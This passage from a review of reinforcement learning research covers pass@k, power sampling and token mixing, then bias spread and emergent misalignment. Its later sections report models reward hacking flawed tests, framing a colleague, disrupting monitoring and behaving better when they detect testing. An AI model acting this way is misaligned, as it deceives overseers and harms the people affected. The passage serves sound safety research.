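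A larger k raises the chance that the judge mistakenly approves faulty reasoning at least once, as well as the chance that the model succeeds by luck. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 1% of its attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those, the chance of at least one false approval in 1,024 attempts is 40%. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by also scoring answers under a stricter rule, which required every run of the judge to approve, and the trained model still did well.

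This result shows that ordinary pass@k overstates the reasoning ability of base models on hard tests with short answers. It is weaker evidence for the acquisition view, because making sound reasoning more frequent is itself a form of reweighting, and a lower score for the base model at k = 1,024 does not mean that it would never find the missing solutions.

### Lost variety and lost ability

A fall in pass@k can mean that a model has lost a method for solving some problems, or only that it uses the method less often. Suppose a model uses one of two methods on each attempt, with equal probability. The first solves 80% of problems and the second solves the other 20%, so pass@1 is 50%. If training makes the model use the first method 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74%, but pass@4 falls from 94% to 87%. With 64 attempts, both the original and trained models score above 99.9%, because the trained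 model still has both methods.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves this trade-off for a model in which training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, each the only one that solves certain problems. Probability added to one strategy must come from another, so every gain in pass@1 lowers success on some problem. A crossover is certain only if, in addition, the strategies able to solve the hardest problems all have below-average success overall. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, there is no such trade-off.

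The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. Each strategy's success rate is fixed, so training can't improve a strategy or build a new one. Liu reads the theorem as showing that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but it shows only what follows from this reweighting view and cannot test whether the view is true.

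In Yang's data, the losses are severe but limited to a few problems. The ProRL base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 competition problems in this way, and neither model fell behind when those problems were excluded.

On the lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished their answers, and more than half of the answers to a typical problem gave the same wrong result. When Yang started ProRL with 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning on nine such problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. Making its output more random would probably not fix this, because Yue and colleagues found that a trained model still trailed its base model after they raised its temperature until its answers were as varied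 as the base model's.

In the same data, DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base model had failed in all 128 attempts, and ProRL solved 11 such problems. Overall pass@k combines gains and losses, so a fall does not rule out gains on individual problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that during the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable early on, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The paper's explanation is that a problem with even one success in eight rollouts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it cannot raise that figure but still narrows the model's answers.

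When a model was updated only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but this training scores each wrong answer as −1, which presumably pushes the model away from its usual mistakes. The curriculum of Cai and colleagues also raised pass@256. Together, these results suggest that the decline in pass@k comes from how developers usually train models and is not inherent in learning from rewards.

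*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. With few samples per problem, training can settle on a wrong answer before the model has sampled the right one. A model can lose a real but rare ability this way, so the crossover is also evidence that reinforcement learning does more than speed up what the model could already do.

### What a limited number of attempts leaves open

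Success at k = 1,000 is of little use to a person who cannot check the answers, since only one of the 1,000 may be right. Large k is practical in programming and formal proof, where a computer can check each attempt. In defense of using large k, Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to find out what a model could do, and that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible.

Failure in every attempt does not prove that a model lacks an ability, however many attempts it gets. With 256 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average will usually fail every time, and so will one that succeeds once in 100,000. With 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has a 4% chance. When Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict results at k = 4,096, the best estimates for the supervised model and one of the GRPO models had the wrong sign.

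The same caution applies to abilities that training seems to have removed. In an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL failed all 4,352 attempts at each of 13 problems that its base model could solve. Those failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.07% on each problem.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a base model already prefers, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce the same gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

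Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately, while power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 40%, and another leads to three answers with probability 20% each. Power sampling that squares the probabilities of complete answers gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 0.12, so the first becomes more likely. Lowering the temperature to square the probabilities of the openings gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the second remains more likely. Power sampling thus favours openings that lead to one likely continuation over those that lead to many unlikely ones.

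Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the base model. This uses almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but requires no training, reward or answer key. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems from the Codex work, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

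| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics, beat it in programming, and kept the base model's pass@k score at large k. Low temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500. *Power-SMC* (2026) later matched or exceeded the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons while running 7 to 40 times faster. A second paper with the main title *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) improved the sampler by rewriting from points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

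These results support the reweighting view on tests where the base model already does fairly well. Harder problems gave a different result.

### Replacing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations on the same model and problems. (They are a different team from the Zhang group that trained small models on word problems.) They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 answers per problem. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

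The first experiment used power sampling on the base model, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, but on AIME it gave no consistent gain. With power sampling, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for always choosing the most likely token. Power sampling also produced more answers that repeated themselves or never finished, so part of the failure may be due to the sampler rather than the idea of sharpening.

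The next method ran the base model and the trained model side by side. When their top choices for the next token agreed, the program sampled the token from the base model, and when they differed, it took the trained model's choice. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet pass@1 reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

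All of these answers began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. Forcing only this first word in the base model's answers raised its score to 13.23%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The 35% figure is somewhat uncertain because extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score without a forced opening varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

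| Method, on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the models disagree | 14.74% |
| Trained model's choice where the models disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The later replacements added 5.2 points beyond the opening, and most of that gain came from the trained model's choice of token. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but imitating this by forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.48%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, while openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up less than 3%.

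The change is larger than "about 4%" may suggest. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed tokens on average. At each of those points the base model ranked another token higher, so it gave the borrowed one a probability of at most 50%. The chance that it would make all 250 choices itself is therefore below one in 10⁷⁵. Its chance of writing an equally good solution is higher, because many other wordings would have worked as well. Still, choices that the base model could plausibly make one at a time can add up to an answer it would almost certainly never write by itself.

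With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the combination also beat both models, solving 67.5% of the problems compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer solved only 61.45%, so the benefit came from mixing them within an answer. The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the combined method uses more compute per attempt because it runs both models at every token.

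The result from Zhang and colleagues undercuts using the crossover to judge the value of training. At k = 256, the trained model's own answers suggest that it gained nothing over the base model, but its choices helped solve more problems when the base model supplied the variety. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model lacked.

### Which version of the reweighting view survives

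The AIME results count against the claim that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's distribution. Sharpening makes likely answers more likely, even when they are wrong. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 10%, one wrong answer has 30%, and the rest is spread over very rare answers. Sharpening by raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 81 times as likely as the correct one. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correctness, and the formula for training with a KL penalty, at β = 0.1, gives the correct answer a probability of 99.96%. Both operations reweight the base model's answers, but only reinforcement learning can promote a solution that is unlikely under the base model.

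A second claim, that a trained model can solve only what its base model can, is doubtful as a general rule. Trained models have solved some problems that their base models failed to solve in 128 or 256 attempts, though the base models might have solved some of these with more attempts.

The evidence best supports a more modest claim. In ordinary training runs on familiar kinds of problems, pass@1 rises mostly because the trained model more reliably solves problems that the base model already solves within tens or hundreds of attempts. Training does this largely by changing a small share of token choices.

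### Rare bad behaviour

Pass@k can also measure behavior if, instead of correct answers, it counts an act that a developer wants to prevent, such as deleting a user's files without permission. An act that occurs in one of every 1,000 replies on average will rarely appear in a single sample, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

| Rate of the act per reply | Seen in 1 sample | Seen in 100 samples | Seen in 1,000 samples | Seen in 10,000 samples |
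|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A safety test that samples one reply per prompt gives little evidence about rare acts on any particular prompt. If an act occurs in one of every 1,000 replies, a developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a service that gives a million replies a day would produce the act about 1,000 times daily.

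Rare failures matter more here than rare successes do in mathematics, because one correct proof among 1,000 attempts is useful only if someone recognizes it, while deleting a folder causes harm even if no one notices.

Small samples can also mislead a developer about what training did. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of an act from one in 1,000 to one in 10. A test with 20 samples would probably find the act only after training, so training would appear to have created it. Sampling the original model a few thousand times would show that it already did this occasionally. That would suggest that training reweighted existing behavior, although a hundredfold increase could still be serious.

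For a fixed number of samples, testing more prompts can reveal more than sampling each prompt more often. If a model misbehaves in one reply out of 1,000 on every prompt, 1,000 replies to one prompt and single replies to 1,000 prompts are equally likely to reveal it. But if it always misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, repeating a harmless prompt reveals nothing, however large k is. In mathematics, Yang found that about a million samples had an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's deficit when spread over 4,000 problems, but a 49% chance when concentrated on 1,000. Safety testers likewise have reason to vary their prompts as well as repeat them.

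Seeing a bad act once in 1,000 samples does not show that the model has a stable disposition towards it. A model can score high at k = 1,000 on one prompt even if it behaves well 99.9% of the time on that prompt and always on others. The act may follow from one unlucky token and disappear when someone rewords the request. It may also be a grading error. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of producing at least one false positive.

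To show that a model is disposed to a behaviour, testers have to measure how often the behaviour occurs across many kinds of prompt and check that the flagged replies really contain it. If training on a narrow task raises that rate in unrelated situations, and the increase persists when testers reword the prompts, this is much stronger evidence of a broad change in behaviour than any single reply.

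## Whether a few rewarded examples shift behaviour broadly

Training a model on one mathematics problem raises its scores across the subject, partly because the model learns to finish its answers, which helps with every question. Prejudice or dishonesty might spread the same way if one example strengthens a habit that the model applies everywhere. Researchers have tested this directly for social bias, but the reinforcement learning evidence on broader misconduct, such as deception and sabotage, comes from much larger training sets.

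### One biased example

In *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (June 2026), Deng, Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train language models on a single biased example, after the models had already undergone large-scale training to make them fair and reliable. According to PulseAugur's *Single biased example can break LLM alignment, study finds*, a short summary of the work, the models began to reason from stereotypes about other social attributes and on other benchmarks.

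Deng, Zhu and colleagues also found that models already more likely to produce biased output were more susceptible. One would expect this from a method that trains a model only on its own samples. With groups of eight rollouts, a model that gives the stereotyped answer in 5% of attempts would produce at least one such answer for the algorithm to reinforce in about 40 times as many groups as a model that gives it in 0.1%.

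The effect also occurs outside stereotypes. Microsoft (2026) reported that further training on a single prompt weakened the safety behaviour of 15 language models well beyond the subject of that prompt.

### One example that passes a fairness test

The University of Michigan group behind the bias result also tried the opposite. *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) uses BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that most major developers report for their models. In the relevant questions, a short text does not reveal which person did something, and the correct answer is that there is not enough information.

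They trained five base models with GRPO on one BBQ question. For comparison, they also tested each untrained model with that question and its answer in the prompt, and the "Instruct" version that each developer had trained at large scale. The table uses the same example throughout. The training did not include StereoSet, another test of stereotyping.

| Model | BBQ, base model | BBQ, trained on one example | BBQ, example in the prompt | BBQ, Instruct version | StereoSet, base model | StereoSet, trained on one example |
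|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 27.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 32.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0% | 96.4% | 68.6% | 95.6% | 9.7% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 76.0% | 5.1% | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0% | 97.8% | 54.8% | 45.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The largest gains are the least informative. BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%, and even a thoroughly prejudiced model would get some questions right. The Mistral base model scored zero on every benchmark, almost certainly because it was not giving answers in the required format. As in the one-problem mathematics experiments, much of the improvement in the last three rows probably comes from learning to give a readable answer.

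Qwen 2.5 is a better test because its BBQ score started at 79.9%. Deng and colleagues trained it on each of eight examples separately, and the score rose to between 87.8% and 92.9%. The best result closed 80% of the gap to the Instruct version. Most of the gain came within a few dozen training steps, and the gain remained when the researchers shuffled the answer options.

They traced the improvement to the reasoning that the models write before answering. One example was enough to bring out a general habit of looking for evidence in the text, finding none, and choosing "not enough information", whatever social group the question concerned. The four other benchmarks also reward this choice, which explains why scores on them rose together. Qwen 2.5 scored even higher with an example in the prompt than after training, so the base model could evidently already reason this way.

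Deng and colleagues conclude that passing such tests does not make a model fair. A model could choose "not enough information" on every ambiguous question and still write a colder reference for a job applicant with a foreign name. Their result is also a reason for some caution about the biased example, because if one rule can raise scores on five benchmarks, the opposite rule, naming someone even without evidence, could lower scores on several of them. So a change in scores on similar multiple-choice tests is weaker evidence of a broad prejudice than a change in letters, advice or decisions would be.

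### How a trait spreads without a reward

In the bias experiments, the training example contained the behaviour that spread. Reinforcement learning can also make a trait more common when the grader does not assess it, if answers with the trait tend to score higher. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

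In reinforcement learning, the population is the set of answers that a model might give to a prompt. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and suppose that one update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w. The factors must average 1, because the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The new average of the trait is then the old average of w × s, so

change in average trait = average(w × s) − average(w) × average(s) = Cov(w, s)

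The right-hand side is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait get larger factors. The full equation has a second term for when the trait changes between generations. The wording of a written answer doesn't change, so that term matters only for traits measured from something other than the wording, such as a model's internal activity.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and ten of them flatter the user. Eight of the ten flattering answers are correct, compared with 45 of the other 90. If an update makes correct answers 1.5 times as likely relative to wrong ones, flattery rises from 10% of answers to 11.1%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. If training continues until the model gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, flattery reaches 8/53, or 15.1%. If only two of the other 90 answers had been correct, it would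 reach 8/10, or 80%.

To check the basic prediction, *Trait Hitchhiking* used GRPO to train a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation tracked the changes. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance contains the same factor as the expected update from a prompt, √(p(1−p)), except that p is now the share of answers with the trait. A trait that starts out rare therefore becomes more or less common only slowly, even if it correlates strongly with reward.

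Like the exponential formula, this calculation leaves out the shared weights through which training on one prompt can change behaviour on others. It can explain why a model becomes more flattering on the questions it trains on, but experiments are needed to show whether the model also becomes more flattering, or more dishonest, elsewhere.

### Misalignment after larger training runs

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give harmful advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Supervised examples contain the bad behaviour in full, so this result did not show that a score alone could have the same effect.

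*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, showed that narrow reinforcement training can shift a model's behaviour broadly. The researchers trained reasoning models on narrow sets of questions, using one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers led to significant misalignment in many subject areas. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on something the model already represents.

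The study also compared safety-trained models with "helpful-only" models, which had received no safety training. The helpful-only models were substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning, a difference that had not appeared with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers.

Nobody deliberately rewards wrong answers in ordinary training, but graders often have flaws. A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw to earn reward without doing the task, for example by making software tests pass without fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack some of the company's real training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests.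 The researchers had told the models about the hacks beforehand, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents that described the hacks.

Outsiders could not check that result with Anthropic's models and environments, so the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3, a family of fully documented open models, and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models. All four trained on programming problems with flawed tests. In one version, the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention them.

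When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings. After training on documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. Misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows the runs in which a model learned to hack after training on documents. Each average covers six tests, including one for whether the model will frame a colleague.

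| Run | Average misalignment, six tests | Frames a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The two runs of each model differ only in their random seed, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of framing a colleague differs by 26 points between runs. The last column shows how much of each average comes from the framing test. Some individual responses were egregious, but a rate of 2% to 4% on the other tests is far too low to call the model generally malicious.

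Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the hacks disabled. Compared with that baseline, average misalignment clearly rose in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The rise was less clear in the smaller Olmo model because it drifted somewhat towards misalignment even without hacking. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, training on the documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so the documents may account for some of the apparent effect of reward in the open models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such rise from training on the documents.

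Other experiments have produced hacking with almost no broader misalignment. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b learned to hack a varied set of programming environments without any hints or documents, and they also hacked in some unfamiliar tasks. They scored close to zero on the misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for a test of disrupting a monitoring system, which Kimi sometimes failed before the training as well. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also taught gpt-oss-20b to hack and found egregious misalignment near zero afterwards.

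### What may explain the disagreement

The starting model is one likely cause. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had already fully trained, showed less misalignment than Olmo in most of the UK experiments. In runs that combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, misalignment rose significantly in both Olmo models and in gpt-oss-20b but fell in gpt-oss-120b. This fits the OpenAI finding that safety-trained models resist better, although Olmo and gpt-oss differ in many other ways.

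Such models can develop emergent misalignment, as Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both did after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. In reinforcement learning, though, a model that seldom behaves maliciously produces little malicious behaviour to reinforce, even if it hacks in every rollout.

How a model understands the hack may also matter. It could see the same shortcut as a clever solution, a way of satisfying a badly written test, or a betrayal of the user, and it would learn a different lesson about how to behave elsewhere in each case. The synthetic documents may have taught models to regard hacking as a distinct kind of misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced its later misalignment, as this account predicts. But when Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, misalignment on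 two tests was highest with the permissive prompts. Also contrary to this account, Kimi and gpt-oss-120b did not become misaligned when they kept hacking despite being forbidden in the strongest terms.

The variety of the hacks is another possible explanation. The UK environments had only three hacks, and each worked on every problem. The environments for Kimi and gpt-oss-120b required many different hacks, so a model might learn separate tricks instead of a general attitude. However, this explanation came after the results, and Anthropic's production environments were probably varied too.

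Golechha and colleagues propose the KL penalty as another possible cause. With a stronger penalty, the Olmo models more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then hacked anyway. The researchers suggest that such a model has memorized the hack without reasoning about it, which might leave its wider behaviour unchanged. They compared only a few runs and do not claim that the penalty is the cause.

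Some of the disagreement may come from how misalignment was measured. The original graders were designed for Anthropic's Claude models, and they sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from weaker models as misaligned. Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter grader that flagged only clear bad intent. They also found that a misaligned Olmo model behaved better when its prompt mentioned testing, so a test can understate misalignment if the model recognizes that it is being tested. The effect was small, and they tested it on only two models.

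### Evidence that the disposition was already there

If training only brings out a disposition that the model already has, it should be possible to bring it out without training. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. They prompted 11 models from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI with 16 examples of bad advice on one subject, such as risky financial advice, and then asked harmless questions about other subjects.

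With no examples, the models gave essentially no misaligned answers. With 16, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers to 21.4% of the questions and Grok 4 to 6.4%, while two of the Qwen models gave none. In a second experiment, the examples were false but mostly harmless, such as common myths about bulls and the colour red. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time, and some misaligned answers appeared with only two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family.

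This is good evidence that some models have a broad pattern of bad answers before anyone trains them on bad examples. Two short examples cannot teach a model how to give harmful advice across medicine, money and personal safety, so training on them can only select a way of answering that the model already has. Training on one BBQ question selected the habit of looking for missing evidence in much the same way.

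The result from Afonin and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model is disposed to harm people, because a model that sees a list of wrong answers may simply continue the list. They explain the result as a conflict between giving safe answers and following the pattern in the prompt. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and when they told it to put the context first, the rate rose to 41.2%. Since a one-sentence instruction nearly eliminates the behaviour, it is not yet a stable disposition. Reinforcement learning could make it one by changing the weights, so that the behaviour no longer depends on the prompt.

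The example also has to match what a particular model has learned. Betley and colleagues put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt without causing emergent misalignment, though fine-tuning on such code did cause it. So training can bring out a disposition even when prompting has failed to.

### How much earlier training protects

Developers try to give models a consistent good character before exposing them to imperfect rewards. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well that character holds up. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. The constitution also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, as markers of how much of the character remained. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking one of the rules.

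One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests came in a particular style. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b answered 82% of new requests in that style, up from 8%. The models with character training answered 60% after 60 steps and had nearly caught up after 120. When the researchers continued to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

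A model trained without the rule against harm learned just as slowly, so the protection did not come specifically from that rule. The rule did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. They had learned to interpret the rule narrowly rather than forgetting it.

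Character training did not stop the models from learning to hack programming tasks either. It helped more on behaviour that the later rewards did not target. After both had learned to hack code, the character-trained models still hacked short writing tasks with exploitable grading about half as often as the original model. The training on harmful requests made the original model lie more on an honesty test, but barely changed how often the character-trained models lied. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, though the preference for America often faded.

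These experiments used one small model and one character-training run for each version of the constitution. They also made the unwanted behaviour unusually easy to learn, because the special style of request appeared in half of each batch and every programming environment was hackable. The experiments suggest that earlier training can limit how far a shift spreads even where it cannot prevent the shift.

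Strong rewards also left behaviour fairly narrow here. After training, the original gpt-oss-20b answered more of the harmful requests written in one other style, but hardly any more of those written plainly. The training run included plain requests, which the model continued to refuse, so the data showed where the new behaviour applied. A run on a single example has no such contrast to show how widely the new behaviour should apply.

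### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source, good behaviour might too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested this in a realistic training run. The researchers wrote conversations designed to test 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as law, education and health. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture using the same amount of computation.

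The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In the comparison most relevant to few-example training, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly.

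| Evaluation outside health (higher is better) | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The first is large and hard to explain by shared subject matter, since a conversation about medication has little in common with a programming task that cannot be solved honestly, though both may require a model to admit what it does not know or cannot do. In another test, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

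This appears to be the same effect as emergent misalignment with the opposite reward, but both the amount of data and the signal were substantial. Five per cent of a large training run can be many conversations, and each had its own criteria for a good response. The health conversations covered a narrow subject, but their criteria rewarded broad virtues, so the result does not show that training on one honest answer about medicine would make a model honest about code.

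The gains also appear to last. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice, and the one with beneficial-trait training declined far less on evaluations outside health. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

It is uncertain how unified such traits are. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11. This is higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations seem to have something in common, but a model that does well on one may do badly on another. If a single trait of good or bad character determined the scores, they would correlate much more strongly.

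### Why variety matters

A model can learn different things from a single rewarded example. If training rewards a stereotyped answer to one question, the model can earn full reward by memorizing that answer, by relying on stereotypes in all questions of that type, or by working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. All three earn the same reward, so the example alone doesn't determine whether the model learns the narrow behaviour or a broader one. The outcome also depends on which behaviour the model already tends towards and how easily its weights can move in that direction. Similarly, in a toy model from the research group Geodesic, small initial advantages grow during training, so what reinforcement learning teaches depends on the strategies a model starts with.

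Training on varied environments favours general strategies, because a strategy that works in every environment is rewarded in all of them. Suppose a run has 100 updates, and each one multiplies the relative weight of every successful strategy by 1.1. With one environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general strategy both grow by a factor of about 13,800, so whichever was more common at the start remains so. If ten environments share the updates equally, each specific trick works in only ten updates and grows by a factor of about 2.6, while the general strategy still grows by a factor of about 13,800. The general strategy could start 5,000 times rarer than a trick and still overtake it, provided the model sampled the general strategy often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it.

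*Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model of this kind to study reasoning that explicitly aims at reward. In the model, such reasoning can become dominant even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more diverse the training has to be.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues put such arguments in measurable terms in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. They checked the decomposition on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

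It is less clear whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of o3 from later in a training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ greatly, so this null result does not refute the o3 finding, but it does show that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not always make a model seek reward.

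The prediction about variety also implies that an effect seen with one example may not be stronger with thousands. A single example can strongly affect a habit the model already shows, such as naming a person without evidence or choosing "not enough information". The evidence that reinforcement learning changes honesty, sabotage or willingness to frame a colleague comes from runs with many prompts, and even there it is inconsistent. Two examples in a prompt can temporarily bring out broadly bad answers in some models, so a lasting shift of that kind may not always need a large dataset. Researchers could test this by rewarding one instance of misconduct in models with different starting rates of it, then measuring their behaviour on open-ended tasks very different from the example.

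Like the one-problem mathematics runs, these experiments trained the model on a single example and nothing else. An attacker who slipped that example into a developer's dataset could not make the developer train on it alone.

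## How many poisoned examples it takes when the rest of the data is clean

Adding clean data protects against poisoning if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, but not if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. If the required share is 0.1%, for example, a developer who trains on ten times as much text forces the attacker to plant ten times as much poisoned text.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. Early work on poisoning this stage generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data.

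### Two hundred and fifty documents

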